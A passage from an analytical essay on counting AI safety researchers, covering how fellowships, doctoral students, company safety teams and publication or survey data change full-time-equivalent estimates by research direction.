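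Counting 500 mentees as full-time researchers would raise McAleese's total of 604 by 83%, while counting their full-time equivalents (FTEs) would raise it by 3–12%. Even the 3–12% includes work outside technical safety.

Programmes that can last longer than a year need a third calculation. The MATS Residency, a salaried programme for researchers with their own long-term agendas, takes up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months each, according to cleverhack. Once such a programme has been running for a while, its size in FTEs is the number of arrivals per year multiplied by the average stay in years. Thirty arrivals a year would give 15 FTEs if everyone stayed six months and 60 if everyone stayed two years.

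| Programme | People | Length | Share of full time | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2025 | 98 | 10 weeks | 100% | 21 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 | 12 weeks | 100% | 31 |
| Extensions from the summer 2026 cohort | 48–96 | 6–12 months | 100% | 24–96 |
| SPAR, one round in 2026 | 500 | 13 weeks | 12.5–50% | 18–71 |
| MATS Residency, when full | 30 a year | 6–24 months | 100% | 15–60 |

The same arithmetic applies to other full-time programmes. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes a fellowship in which each participant would contribute 0.20 FTE, not counting extensions. cleverhack's directory lists the ERA fellowship in Cambridge at 10 weeks (0.22 FTE), LASR Labs in London at 13 weeks (0.28) and the Astra Fellowship at Constellation at five months (0.42). Counting each fellow as one FTE therefore overstates the work in these programmes by a factor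 of two to five.

None of these conversions separates technical safety from other subjects. MATS also takes fellows in policy, governance and forecasting, and its autumn 2026 programme added biosecurity and the founding of new organisations. The conversions also count time spent learning as research. MATS fellows attend workshops and seminars, and many SPAR mentees have never done research. Including these hours is reasonable in a measure of time spent, but the total does not represent the output of that many experienced researchers.

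A count can also include mentors' work twice. SPAR mentors choose to give between 2 and 10 hours a week, and many already have full-time jobs at organisations such as Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. A count that includes those jobs in full should not add the mentoring hours.

### Doctoral students

A count without doctoral students would miss people who do much of the research at universities. A professor may set a group's direction and supervise several papers, while students run experiments and write code. Training programmes also treat experienced students as researchers. SPAR looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. In 2025, it let senior graduate students propose any AI safety project, on the same terms as professors and technical staff at AI companies.

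The argument against counting each student as one FTE is that students also take courses, teach and write papers on other subjects. A group known for safety may also have students whose theses are about something else, which an outsider can't easily tell from the team page.

Students and fellows can also change topics quickly, which makes it hard to assign them to a research direction, and a label that was right could be wrong within a year. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* includes a researcher who had been an intern at Geodesic, a small AI safety group, and had then led a project on multimodal and multilingual reasoning at Qualcomm. By the time of the fellowship, he was a visiting researcher at a Cambridge laboratory, working on uncertainty in medical diagnosis. Another fellow, a master's student in Zurich, had worked on detecting deception in language models but was now mainly interested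 in mechanistic interpretability.

The way students are counted can greatly change a group's estimated size. McAleese lists David Krueger's group at 15 FTEs, the most of any group led by one professor, but doesn't give its composition. If the group consisted of Krueger and 14 doctoral students, counting everyone in full would give 15 FTEs, and excluding students would give 1. If each student spent one day a week on teaching and courses, and a quarter of the remaining time on work unrelated to safety, each would count as 0.6 FTE and the group would total 9.4.

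McAleese places the group in reinforcement-learning safety, which would then have 29, about 23 or 15 FTEs, depending on how the group's members are counted. The group's composition is hypothetical, and the range would be narrower if it included any postdocs or research staff.

The effect on the whole field is much smaller. The 12 groups led by one professor have 95 FTEs in total, so students account for at most about 83 if each professor counts as one. Counting each of those students as 0.6 FTE would lower McAleese's total from 604 to 571, and excluding them would lower it to 521. Even that 14% drop is smaller than the likely error from organisations he missed.

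Counting doctoral students by the share of their time they spend on safety research is better than counting them all in full or leaving them out. If nobody has asked the students how they divide their time, a range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure.

### One person on three lists

A fellow can appear under a programme, a host organisation and an employer in the same year. MATS fellows who work with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical research group, spend the summer in ARC's offices. If one of them started a job at Redwood Research in September, MATS, ARC and Redwood could each list that person during the year. McAleese has a row for each organisation, so the same researcher could add one FTE each to miscellaneous research, theory and control.

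The person's actual contribution for the year is 0.59 FTE, much less than three. Twelve weeks at ARC make 0.26 FTE, and four months at Redwood make 0.33. Counting everyone on a fixed date, as the OECD recommends for headcounts, would avoid counting both the fellowship and the later job. But a July count would still include the person under both MATS and ARC. One visitor noticeably changes the count for a group as small as ARC, which has 4 FTEs in the table.

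MATS says that people from its stream of projects led by Anthropic researchers often go on to long-term jobs at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI. Some people also do several fellowships. One researcher listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* had already completed both LASR and MATS, though not necessarily in the same year.

Shared offices also create overlaps. PIBBSS and LISA each have a row in McAleese's table, but PIBBSS fellows worked at LISA in 2024. LASR Labs is based at LISA, and Pivotal places its fellows there, with mentors from organisations including Google DeepMind and Redwood. McAleese's row for LISA includes "related programs", so he may have meant it to cover some of these fellows, but he doesn't name the programmes.

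If every one of the 83 FTEs at training programmes and shared workplaces also appeared in another row, the total without duplicates would be 521 instead of 604. The overlap is probably smaller, because these entries include permanent staff and fellows whose hosts McAleese did not list.

Adding alumni totals to employers' headcounts would cause much more double-counting. By mid-2026, MATS had 527 alumni, and 80% of those who had finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, so those headcounts would already include many of them.

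One solution is to assign each person's time to whoever pays for it. A MATS fellow at ARC would then be counted under MATS during the summer, and under their new employer from the first day of the job. But this rule fails for unpaid work. In 2025, SPAR did not pay its mentees and let them join more than one project, contacting them only if their total commitment exceeded 30 hours a week. For such programmes, the organiser would need a record that lists each person once, with their hours.

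### Projects as a guide to research directions

Fellowship listings describe each project, so they give more detail on research directions than team pages do. In December 2026, Pranjal Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. (At MATS, a stream is a group of projects under one or more mentors.) Garg labeled each project or stream with research themes to see where the field was "betting" on training new researchers.

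SPAR's figures for spring 2026 show what a breakdown by theme looks like. The percentages use the 137 projects on SPAR's website.

| Research area | Projects | Share of 137 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, evaluations and control | About 58 | 42% |
| Policy and governance | About 45 | 33% |
| Security | About 21 | 15% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 18 | 13% |
| Biosecurity | 11 | 8% |
| Philosophy of AI | 7 | 5% |
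| AI welfare | 6 | 4% |

The area counts add up to 166 projects, or 121% of the total, because one project can have several labels. For example, a project led by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun on detecting signs of deception inside a model is labeled alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. A project count therefore has the same double-counting problem as an agenda count.

The three areas closest to technical safety (alignment, evaluations and control; security; and mechanistic interpretability) account for 97 of the 166 labels (58%). If mentees' time follows the same proportions, a round of 500 people would contribute about 10–41 technical FTEs instead of 18–71.

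Mechanistic interpretability has 19% of those 97 labels, almost the same as interpretability's 20% share of McAleese's FTEs. This only weakly supports his figure, because a list of projects shows what mentors want help with and think a newcomer can make progress on in a few months, not how many people work on it. An agenda that needs expensive computing, confidential access or years of preparation could employ many people but offer few projects, while a small agenda with an enthusiastic mentor could offer several.

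The unit of counting also differs between programmes. The Anthropic stream at MATS has many mentors and covers control, scalable oversight, model internals, security and other subjects. MATS fellows get about a week to try out projects before they submit their preferences, so the stream's description doesn't show how many people will end up in each area. At ARC, most fellows work on more than one project. AI Safety Camp also hosts advocacy, including a five-person project in early 2025 to expand the campaign group PauseAI.

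Projects vary too much in size for a count of projects to replace a count of people. In 2025, SPAR told mentors that a project's participants could contribute between 5 and 100 hours a week in total. At those rates, 18 interpretability projects could occupy from two to 45 people full time for three months.

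## How are safety staff inside AI companies and government institutes counted?

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI, 5 at Meta and 50 at the UK AI Security Institute. These 140 FTEs are almost a quarter of its technical total of 604. The four companies employ thousands of people and don't publish how many of them work on safety, so their figures depend heavily on who counts as safety staff.

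### McAleese's figures for the companies

McAleese counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and estimated their size from research agendas and outputs. One reader of his post thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had "40+ people now", at least a third more than in the table. McAleese told another reader that he could be underestimating Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because both had been growing rapidly.

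An estimate based on outputs is likely to miss people whose work goes into a product or an internal tool, and it can also miss whole teams. For each company, Arb Research lists "some names" of people connected with safety: 29 for Google DeepMind, 23 for Anthropic, 19 for Meta and 17 for OpenAI. The lists are deliberately incomplete, but those for OpenAI and Meta have more names than McAleese estimates for the whole team at each company, and the one for Google DeepMind has almost as many.

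Some people on the lists are not full-time safety employees. Zico Kolter, on OpenAI's list, is a university professor and a member of the company's board. But part-time staff are probably not the main reason Arb Research lists 19 people at Meta while McAleese counts 5. McAleese's row covers only the alignment and safety team in Meta's new superintelligence division, while Arb Research also includes an alignment group in FAIR, Meta's older research laboratory, which probably explains more of the gap.

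Another reason the figure of 15 people for OpenAI looks low is that the company listed eight safety subteams and projects in 2026, which would average fewer than two people each. Two of the eight were on interpretability, and three were on evaluations and preparedness for dangerous capabilities.

McAleese's figure of 15 is close to an older, narrower one from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. He was counting people concerned with much more capable future systems, so his figure would exclude many who make current products safer. McAleese does not cite Kokotajlo's figure, and the similarity may be a coincidence.

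### Safety staff as a share of all staff

Arb Research puts a ceiling on the share of each company's employees who work on safety, rather than estimating the size of its safety team. The ceilings are 5% for Anthropic, 3% for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2% for Meta and 1% for xAI. Which ceiling belongs to which company is inferred from other rows of the same table. For example, Meta is the company that did not sign the EU's code of practice for AI models, and xAI is the one that signed only the safety chapter. Google DeepMind and OpenAI are harder to tell apart, but they have the same ceiling.

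Multiplying the maximum share of employees who work on safety by the total number of employees gives an upper bound on the size of the safety team. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) puts OpenAI's workforce at about 4,500 in March 2026, a few months after Arb Research published its review. Three per cent of that is 135 people, nine times McAleese's figure. The bound for late 2025 would be somewhat lower if the company was still growing.

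The best-known count of company staff, from Olson's March 2026 column, does not fit the bound. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

OpenAI's 200 safety staff would be 4.4% of its 4,500 employees, well above Arb Research's ceiling. Either one of the figures is wrong or Olson included jobs that Arb Research left out. The second is plausible, because Mentat notes that the column does not define a safety role, and that alignment research, attacking models to find weaknesses, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. Trust and safety teams mostly deal with users who abuse a product, so including them could add many people who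 do no alignment research.

Subtracting OpenAI and xAI from Olson's total leaves about 170 safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, compared with McAleese's 70. That is about 2.4 times as many, a much smaller gap than for OpenAI, where Olson's figure is 13 times McAleese's.

These sources don't give separate staff numbers for the other companies, so the limit on their safety staff is less precise. If the four companies had 11,000 employees, about 6,500 of them worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Even if all 6,500 had worked at Anthropic, which has the highest ceiling (5% of staff), at most 325 would have been safety staff. Adding OpenAI's 135 gives a generous limit of 460 for the four companies. McAleese's table lists 85 FTEs for the same four, none at xAI.

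For Meta, the calculation depends on what "all" staff means. The company employs tens of thousands of people, most of whom do not help build AI models. Two per cent of the whole company would be well over a thousand people, which is too large a figure to help estimate whether its safety team has 5 members or 50.

The share of a company's employees who work on safety can also change while the number of safety staff stays the same. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. If it reached that number and still had 200 safety staff, their share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%.

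None of the staff figures includes the work of AI agents, which now do a growing share of the research at these companies. Arb Research labels its row of upper bounds "Not counting the AIs".

Published research can't replace the missing staff numbers, because safety's share of a company's publications can be far from its share of the staff. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But a commenter pointed out that Finke had left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, so the fall may partly reflect where the company publishes. Another explained that the companies don't publish most of their research on making their language models more capable, while Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated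 to those models.

### What companies and governments have disclosed

The simplest way to learn the size of a safety team is to ask the company. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, does this in the survey for its safety report cards. The Institute asks for the number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers on each technical safety team, and tells companies to "count each individual only once, based on their primary team". It also asks them to distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, from more fundamental research. Full answers would remove most double-counting and show how much of the work is on current products.

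Five companies returned the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Only Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, gave a headcount. OpenAI named its two team leaders and eight subteams and projects. Anthropic listed four areas of work "and more". Meta named two teams, one for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment and one for AI security.

Z.ai's answers show how much a staff count depends on which teams a company includes. For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, it reported 20 to 30 technical FTEs in its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Post-training turns a model trained to predict text into a usable assistant. Seven months later, the company listed only a "Safety Center" for product safety, with "10+" FTEs. It may have employed the same people throughout, since its second answer left out two of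 the three earlier teams.

Government institutes are a little more open about staff numbers. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, says it has more than 100 technical staff. McAleese counts 50 there in his technical table and another 25 in his non-technical table. It is the only government body in his technical table with more than one FTE.

McAleese counts two other government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (10 FTEs) and the European AI Office (50 FTEs), entirely under governance. The US center also tests models, and OpenAI named both it and the UK institute in its survey answers as government testers whose full findings may stay private. Moving the US center's 10 FTEs to the technical table and counting 100 at the UK institute would raise the evaluations total from 100 FTEs to 160. That total is too high, because some of the UK institute's staff work on alignment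 and control.

The published figures cover different kinds of work, so a higher number for a later date does not necessarily mean a team has grown.

| Organisation | Safety staff | Date | Source | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 2025 | McAleese | Full-time technical safety teams |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 2025 | McAleese | Full-time technical safety teams |
| Google DeepMind | 40+ | 2025 | Reader of McAleese's post | "Safety team" |
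| OpenAI | About 16, down from 30 | August 2024 | Kokotajlo, in Fortune | People working on AGI safety |
| OpenAI | 15 | 2025 | McAleese | Full-time technical safety teams |
| OpenAI | About 200 | March 2026 | Olson, as summarised by Mentat | Full-time safety roles, undefined |
| Meta | 5 | 2025 | McAleese | Alignment and safety team in one division |
| xAI | 2–3 | March 2026 | Olson, as summarised by Mentat | Full-time safety roles, undefined |
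| Z.ai | 20–30 | December 2025 | Company, to the Future of Life Institute | Includes evaluation and post-training |
| Z.ai | 10+ | July 2026 | Company, to the Future of Life Institute | Product safety |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 2025 | McAleese | Technical staff |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 | 2026 | The institute | Technical staff |

### Departures and reorganisations in 2026

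OpenAI reorganised its safety work at least twice in 2026. In February, it closed its Mission Alignment team and moved the members to other divisions, according to Çıtak's *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (2026). In July, it put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left at the same time, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily.

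McAleese looks for teams that work on safety full time, so his rule is harder to apply when reporting lines change. If a company closes a safety team and its members continue the same work in a product group, his method would miss all of them, even though just as many people work on safety. A survey of how people spend their time would still count them.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four people who had left OpenAI by mid-August: Heidecke; Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Even if all four counted as technical staff, their departure would remove only 2% of Olson's 200, though it would remove more than a quarter of McAleese's 15. News coverage of departures focuses on senior people and rarely mentions engineers hired in the same month, so it cannot show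 whether a team is shrinking.

Before these changes, the Future of Life Institute had already advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity" in its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*. A year later, the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. This is compatible with Olson's figure of two or three people, though Arb Research lists nine names and two teams there, nominally working on misuse.

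### Do people who train deployed models count?

Including or excluding iterative alignment, the routine work of post-training teams, affects the total more than any of these disagreements. Arb Research puts this work at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense".

Arb Research does not seem to count all these people as safety staff when it compares companies. Its upper limits for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI add up to about 460 safety employees. The other 40 or more people could work at Meta, in China or elsewhere, but only if those four companies were at their limits and almost all their safety employees did iterative alignment.

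The best argument for including post-training staff is that they do alignment in the ordinary sense of the word. They make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and hundreds of millions of people use those models. Their approach of finding and correcting faults one at a time may also be enough if language models can scale to human-level AI without sudden changes in behaviour and if deception remains difficult for them.

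These staff are also hard to separate from recognised safety researchers. Arb Research lists Jan Leike of Anthropic and Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind both under iterative alignment and among their companies' safety staff. A paper by Alex Irpan and colleagues on training models to resist flattery and jailbreaks appears both as a Google DeepMind safety output and under iterative alignment. Excluding everyone in post-training could also lower the count of safety researchers when their work succeeds. Google DeepMind's safety team expects to spend more of its time getting alignment methods into Gemini, and if some of its members joined the Gemini training team to do so, they would no longer be counted.

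The argument against including these staff is that people usually make such counts to find work that too few others are doing. A company has to make its model follow instructions in order to sell it, so it would pay for much of this work even if it had no concern about long-term risk. Including 500 people whom the market already supports would make the field look much better staffed without adding anyone to its neglected areas.

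Post-training teams also do a lot besides alignment. The same people may spend one month making a model more honest and the next making it better at programming. Post-training also reduces the most serious risks only if its assumptions hold. One that Arb Research lists is that training does not give a model hidden goals. Researchers who doubt this may think routine training hides misalignment rather than removes it, and would not want to count the work as progress.

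Counting working time would settle part of the dispute. If 500 post-training staff each spent a fifth of the year making models behave well, they would add 100 FTEs. Arb Research may have already made a reduction like this, and that may be what "in some sense" means. The safest approach is to list iterative alignment separately, so that readers can include or exclude it.

### What each rule does to the totals

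The table counts the people on McAleese's list in four ways. The first column leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the UK institute, and the second uses McAleese's own figures. The third uses Olson's 373 safety staff for the four companies and 100 for the UK institute. It splits the 170 people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind 4 to 3, as in McAleese's figures. The fourth adds 500 FTEs of iterative alignment to McAleese's figures under LLM safety, the closest category. All four columns assign each organisation to one category, as McAleese does, and put xAI under LLM safety.

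| Direction | No companies or UK institute | McAleese's figures | All safety roles | McAleese plus iterative alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 82 (18%) | 122 (20%) | 179 (19%) | 122 (11%) |
| Evaluations | 50 (11%) | 100 (17%) | 150 (16%) | 100 (9%) |
| LLM safety | 62 (13%) | 82 (14%) | 270 (29%) | 582 (53%) |
| AI control | 11 (2%) | 11 (2%) | 11 (1%) | 11 (1%) |
| Miscellaneous | 160 (34%) | 190 (31%) | 233 (25%) | 190 (17%) |
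| All others | 99 (21%) | 99 (16%) | 99 (11%) | 99 (9%) |
| Total | 464 | 604 | 942 | 1,104 |

The total more than doubles from the first column to the last. Using Olson's figures and adding iterative alignment would bring the total to 1,442, minus any post-training staff she had already counted. Replacing the 500 with Gavin Leech's 2023 estimate of about 1,000 would bring the last column's total to 1,604.

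The count for LLM safety changes most, from 62 FTEs to 582. It becomes the largest category in the third column, mainly because it includes all 200 people counted at OpenAI, and makes up more than half the field in the fourth. Interpretability's share falls from 20% to 11% when iterative alignment is counted, although its headcount stays the same. Anyone comparing shares from two sources therefore needs to check whether both include post-training.

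The control row stays the same throughout only because none of the companies is labeled "control". OpenAI lists "safety oversight & control" among its safety subteams and projects, and if 5% of its 200 safety staff worked on control, the category would grow from 11 FTEs to 21. A wider inclusion rule increases the counts for small directions only if someone also finds out what the added people work on.

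## Do surveys, publications and online profiles show the same distribution?

McAleese and Arb Research guessed at most of their staff figures. Published papers, surveys and online profiles don't depend on those guesses, so they can be used to check them. They broadly support both counts' finding that many people work on interpretability and few on agent foundations. The evidence on evaluations and control is much less clear, and McAleese's list seems to omit many researchers in China and at universities.

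### What safety researchers publish

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examines 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025, seven of them on machine learning or language processing and three on AI ethics. It is mainly about how rarely safety research deals with harm to Black communities, but it also divides the safety papers by topic.

A language model read every title and abstract and classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or other machine learning. It then reread the candidates more closely, and Silva and Oduro kept the 2,182 papers for which safety was a main goal. Their definition of safety covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, so work on making an ordinary image classifier more robust counts as reliability. When a model from a different company repeated the work on a sample, it put 85% of the papers in the same group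 of topics.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, covers 2,328 safety papers from three of the same conferences between 2019 and 2026. It uses a similar list of topics and a model from the same developer, so the two studies may share some mistakes.

| Main topic | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
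| Interpretability | 761 (35%) | 657 (28%) |
| Red-teaming | 422 (19%) | 286 (12%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18%) | 457 (20%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 (6%) | 298 (13%) |
| Safeguards | 124 (6%) | 199 (9%) |
| Evaluations and auditing | 115 (5%) | 55 (2%) |
| Scalable oversight | 113 (5%) | 164 (7%) |
| Agent foundations | 37 (2%) | 27 (1%) |
| Monitoring | 18 (1%) | 53 (2%) |
| Scheming and deception | 14 (1%) | 34 (1%) |
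| Control | 2 (0.1%) | 9 (0.4%) |
| All others | 51 (2%) | 89 (4%) |

The shares of papers on red-teaming and on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes) differ between the studies, but the two topics together make up 25% of the papers in both. The models apparently differed in how they divided papers about attacking AI systems or resisting attacks between the two topics.

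Interpretability is the largest topic in both studies, and its share is higher than the 20% of FTEs it has in McAleese's table. Agent foundations has a share close to the 1% in his table. Evaluations make up 5% of Silva and Oduro's papers if red-teaming is excluded, well below McAleese's 17%, but 25% if it is included. Arb Research counts red-teaming as a kind of evaluation.

Silva and Oduro also found that the mix of safety papers changed greatly between 2020 and 2025. The share on interpretability and understanding fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, and the share on agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. A combined group covering robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. About two thirds of this group's papers over the six years are on red-teaming or alignment training and only two are on control, so the rise does not mean that AI control has grown.

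The 2020 shares are based on 34 papers, including 19 on interpretability and understanding and six on agent foundations. By 2025 there were 1,282 safety papers, with about 417 (32.5%) on interpretability and understanding and about eight (0.6%) on agent foundations. The number of agent foundations papers therefore stayed about the same while the total grew 38-fold, so the area's smaller share is not evidence that people left it.

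The early figures also conflict with those in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, where adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The difference may come from definitions, since Silva and Oduro put robustness research on narrow vision models under reliability. With only 26 safety papers from 2020 in one study and 34 in the other, a few borderline cases can change the order. The shares for 2025 are much more reliable.

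### Why shares of papers are not shares of people

A research direction's share of papers equals its share of people only if researchers in every direction publish at the same rate. Suppose 30 people work on interpretability and 30 on control. If the interpretability researchers average two conference papers a year and the control researchers average half a paper, interpretability produces 60 papers a year and control produces 15. Interpretability then has 80% of the papers but 50% of the people.

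The real figures for control suggest a large difference of this kind. Silva and Oduro found two papers on it in six years, whereas Arb Research listed 22 outputs in a single year. Redwood Research alone has 10 FTEs in McAleese's table, so a direction can employ full-time researchers and still have almost no papers at these conferences. Some control research may instead be counted under monitoring or red-teaming, because each paper gets only one main topic.

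Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. They excluded the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers publish many evaluations, so their 5% figure for evaluations is probably too low.

No peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Much of the latest work appears as preprints and blog posts, so they added papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their collection. Research databases also have gaps. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open index, and had to collect them from the company's website.

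### What surveys ask researchers

A survey could avoid these problems by asking researchers how they divide their time. Two recent surveys of the field asked about other things.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio recruited almost all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. There is no response rate, because nobody knows how many eligible people saw the posts. About 60% of the respondents had been in the field for less than two years, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

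AE Studio asked survey respondents how promising each research direction was, using the groups in the 2023 edition of Arb Research's review. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical approaches such as fine-tuning and preventing deception. They were less keen on getting AI to solve the alignment problem, and least keen on theory. This ranking resembles the order of group sizes in Arb Research's 2025 estimates, where interpretability and evaluations are the largest groups and theory is one of the smallest.

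The similarity only weakly supports those estimates, since ratings of how promising an area is cannot be converted into the share of people working on it. Someone who works on theory may still think evaluations are more promising, and someone who works on evaluations may rate them highly because they work on them. AE Studio suspects that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability partly because they can make quick, measurable progress there.

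*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) did ask people in AI safety or ethics what they work on, but offered only four broad areas. Of the 93 respondents, 32 (34%) chose technical research, 26 sociotechnical research, 25 governance and 10 normative questions. By comparison, technical researchers make up 55% of McAleese's combined total.

This doesn't show that McAleese's share is wrong. The survey includes ethics, which he mostly leaves out, and Bo and colleagues made an extra effort to recruit from underrepresented areas. The make-up of their sample also depends heavily on where they recruited. They found most respondents through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and 71% of the sample worked in academia, while university groups and centres have only about a fifth of the technical FTEs in McAleese's table.

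### Counting online profiles

Researchers can list their interests as tags on their Google Scholar profiles, so anyone can count the people who use a given tag. For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese searched the tag "AI governance" to look for governance researchers he had missed. He found about 45 people, of whom about eight worked outside the organisations on his list. By 2025, more than 300 profiles had the tag.

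That is growth of almost 90% a year, but some of it probably comes from existing researchers adding the tag as it became popular. Other people may keep a tag after they change subject, use a broader one such as machine learning, or have no profile. Tags also don't show how much time someone spends on a subject. One person can choose several, which causes the same double-counting as listing a researcher under several agendas.

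LinkedIn résumés contain more detail but are hard to turn into a count. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) used them in *How much technical talent is there?* to look for IT consultancy employees who could do technical machine learning research and might staff alignment projects. They found 403 suitable firms with 3.27 million employees in total.

Two reviewers first labelled 585 résumés by hand, 153 as qualified and 432 as not. Three keyword filters and three language models then judged the employees' résumés. A statistical model combined the six verdicts, allowing for mistakes that the filters and language models often shared. For some firms, the team had only the number of keyword matches, so it simulated individual verdicts from those numbers. The final estimate was 1,121 qualified people, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165.

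On the hand-labelled résumés, the combined method recognised 79% of the qualified people (its sensitivity) and correctly rejected 92.6% of the rest (its specificity). Qualified people are extremely rare at these firms, so at these rates false positives would far outnumber correct identifications. If 1,121 of the 3.27 million employees were really qualified, the method would correctly find fewer than 900 of them and wrongly accept about 242,000 others (7.4%).

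To handle this, the statistical model starts with an assumed share of qualified staff, which averages 10% at firms with fewer than 100 employees and 0.1% at those with more than 10,000. At the largest firms, a positive result from the combined method raises the chance that someone is qualified from 0.1% to only about 1%. The total therefore depends heavily on the assumed shares.

Schons and colleagues tested the method on well-known AI companies, and it found 9 qualified researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees. They call this implausibly low and explain that no language model had read the Anthropic résumés and that the assumed shares were meant for consultancies. Language models did read the OpenAI résumés and each accepted between 397 and 845 people, but the final estimate for OpenAI was only 96.

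A count of alignment researchers would be even more vulnerable to false positives. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, used employee profiles to estimate that about 519,000 people in the United States develop AI systems. This is much lower than earlier counts of the AI workforce because CSET left out people who only use AI tools in other jobs. A classifier that wrongly marked 1% of the 519,000 as safety researchers would add about 5,200 people, more than eight times McAleese's technical total.

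The choice of keywords can cause the opposite error. Schons and colleagues took some of their positive examples from alignment organisations, and one of the resulting filters matches terms such as "interpretability", "evals" and "mats scholar". Such a filter is good at finding people who resemble the known community, but it can miss people who describe similar work in other words.

### Estimating the people on neither list

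Researchers can use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many people are on neither. This works because the same individuals turn up on different lists more often in a small population than in a large one. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, and *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) gives other uses, such as estimating the number of victims of a crime.

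Suppose a list of names from team pages has 300 people and a list of conference authors has 200, with 100 people on both. Half of the authors are on the staff list, so the staff list presumably covers half of the whole field. The estimated total is

first list × second list ÷ overlap = 300 × 200 ÷ 100 = 600.

The two lists contain 400 different people, so about 200 are missing from both.

This formula assumes that people on one list are no more likely than anyone else to be on the other. The assumption fails when both lists come from the same community, because well-connected people are more likely than outsiders to be on each list. For example, a field might have 500 people inside the community and 500 outside it. If each list includes half of the insiders but only a tenth of the outsiders, it has 250 + 50 = 300 names. If the lists are otherwise independent, 125 insiders and 5 outsiders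 are on both. The formula then gives 300 × 300 ÷ 130, or about 692 people, which is over 300 fewer than the actual 1,000.

McAleese's Google Scholar search gives a rough estimate of how many governance researchers his list missed. About 37 of the 45 people with the governance tag worked at organisations he had already listed. If they were typical, his list covered about 82% of governance researchers, and the true total was about 22% higher than his count. But people who describe their field as "AI governance" are probably more likely than other governance researchers to work at organisations he knew, so 22% is likely too low.

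Conference papers come from a much wider group. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* checked the full texts for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found them in about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers overall, but in only 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. If McAleese's list also covered 16% of the people in technical safety, his 604 FTEs would imply a total of more than 3,800.

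That estimate is almost certainly too high because the overlap between the two lists is too small. Many academics spend only part of the year on a safety paper, and full-time staff at safety organisations often publish elsewhere. The two lists also cover different organisations, and the search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations. Still, the number of missing researchers could be anything from a fifth of McAleese's total to several times as many, depending on the second list used.

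### Researchers in China and at universities

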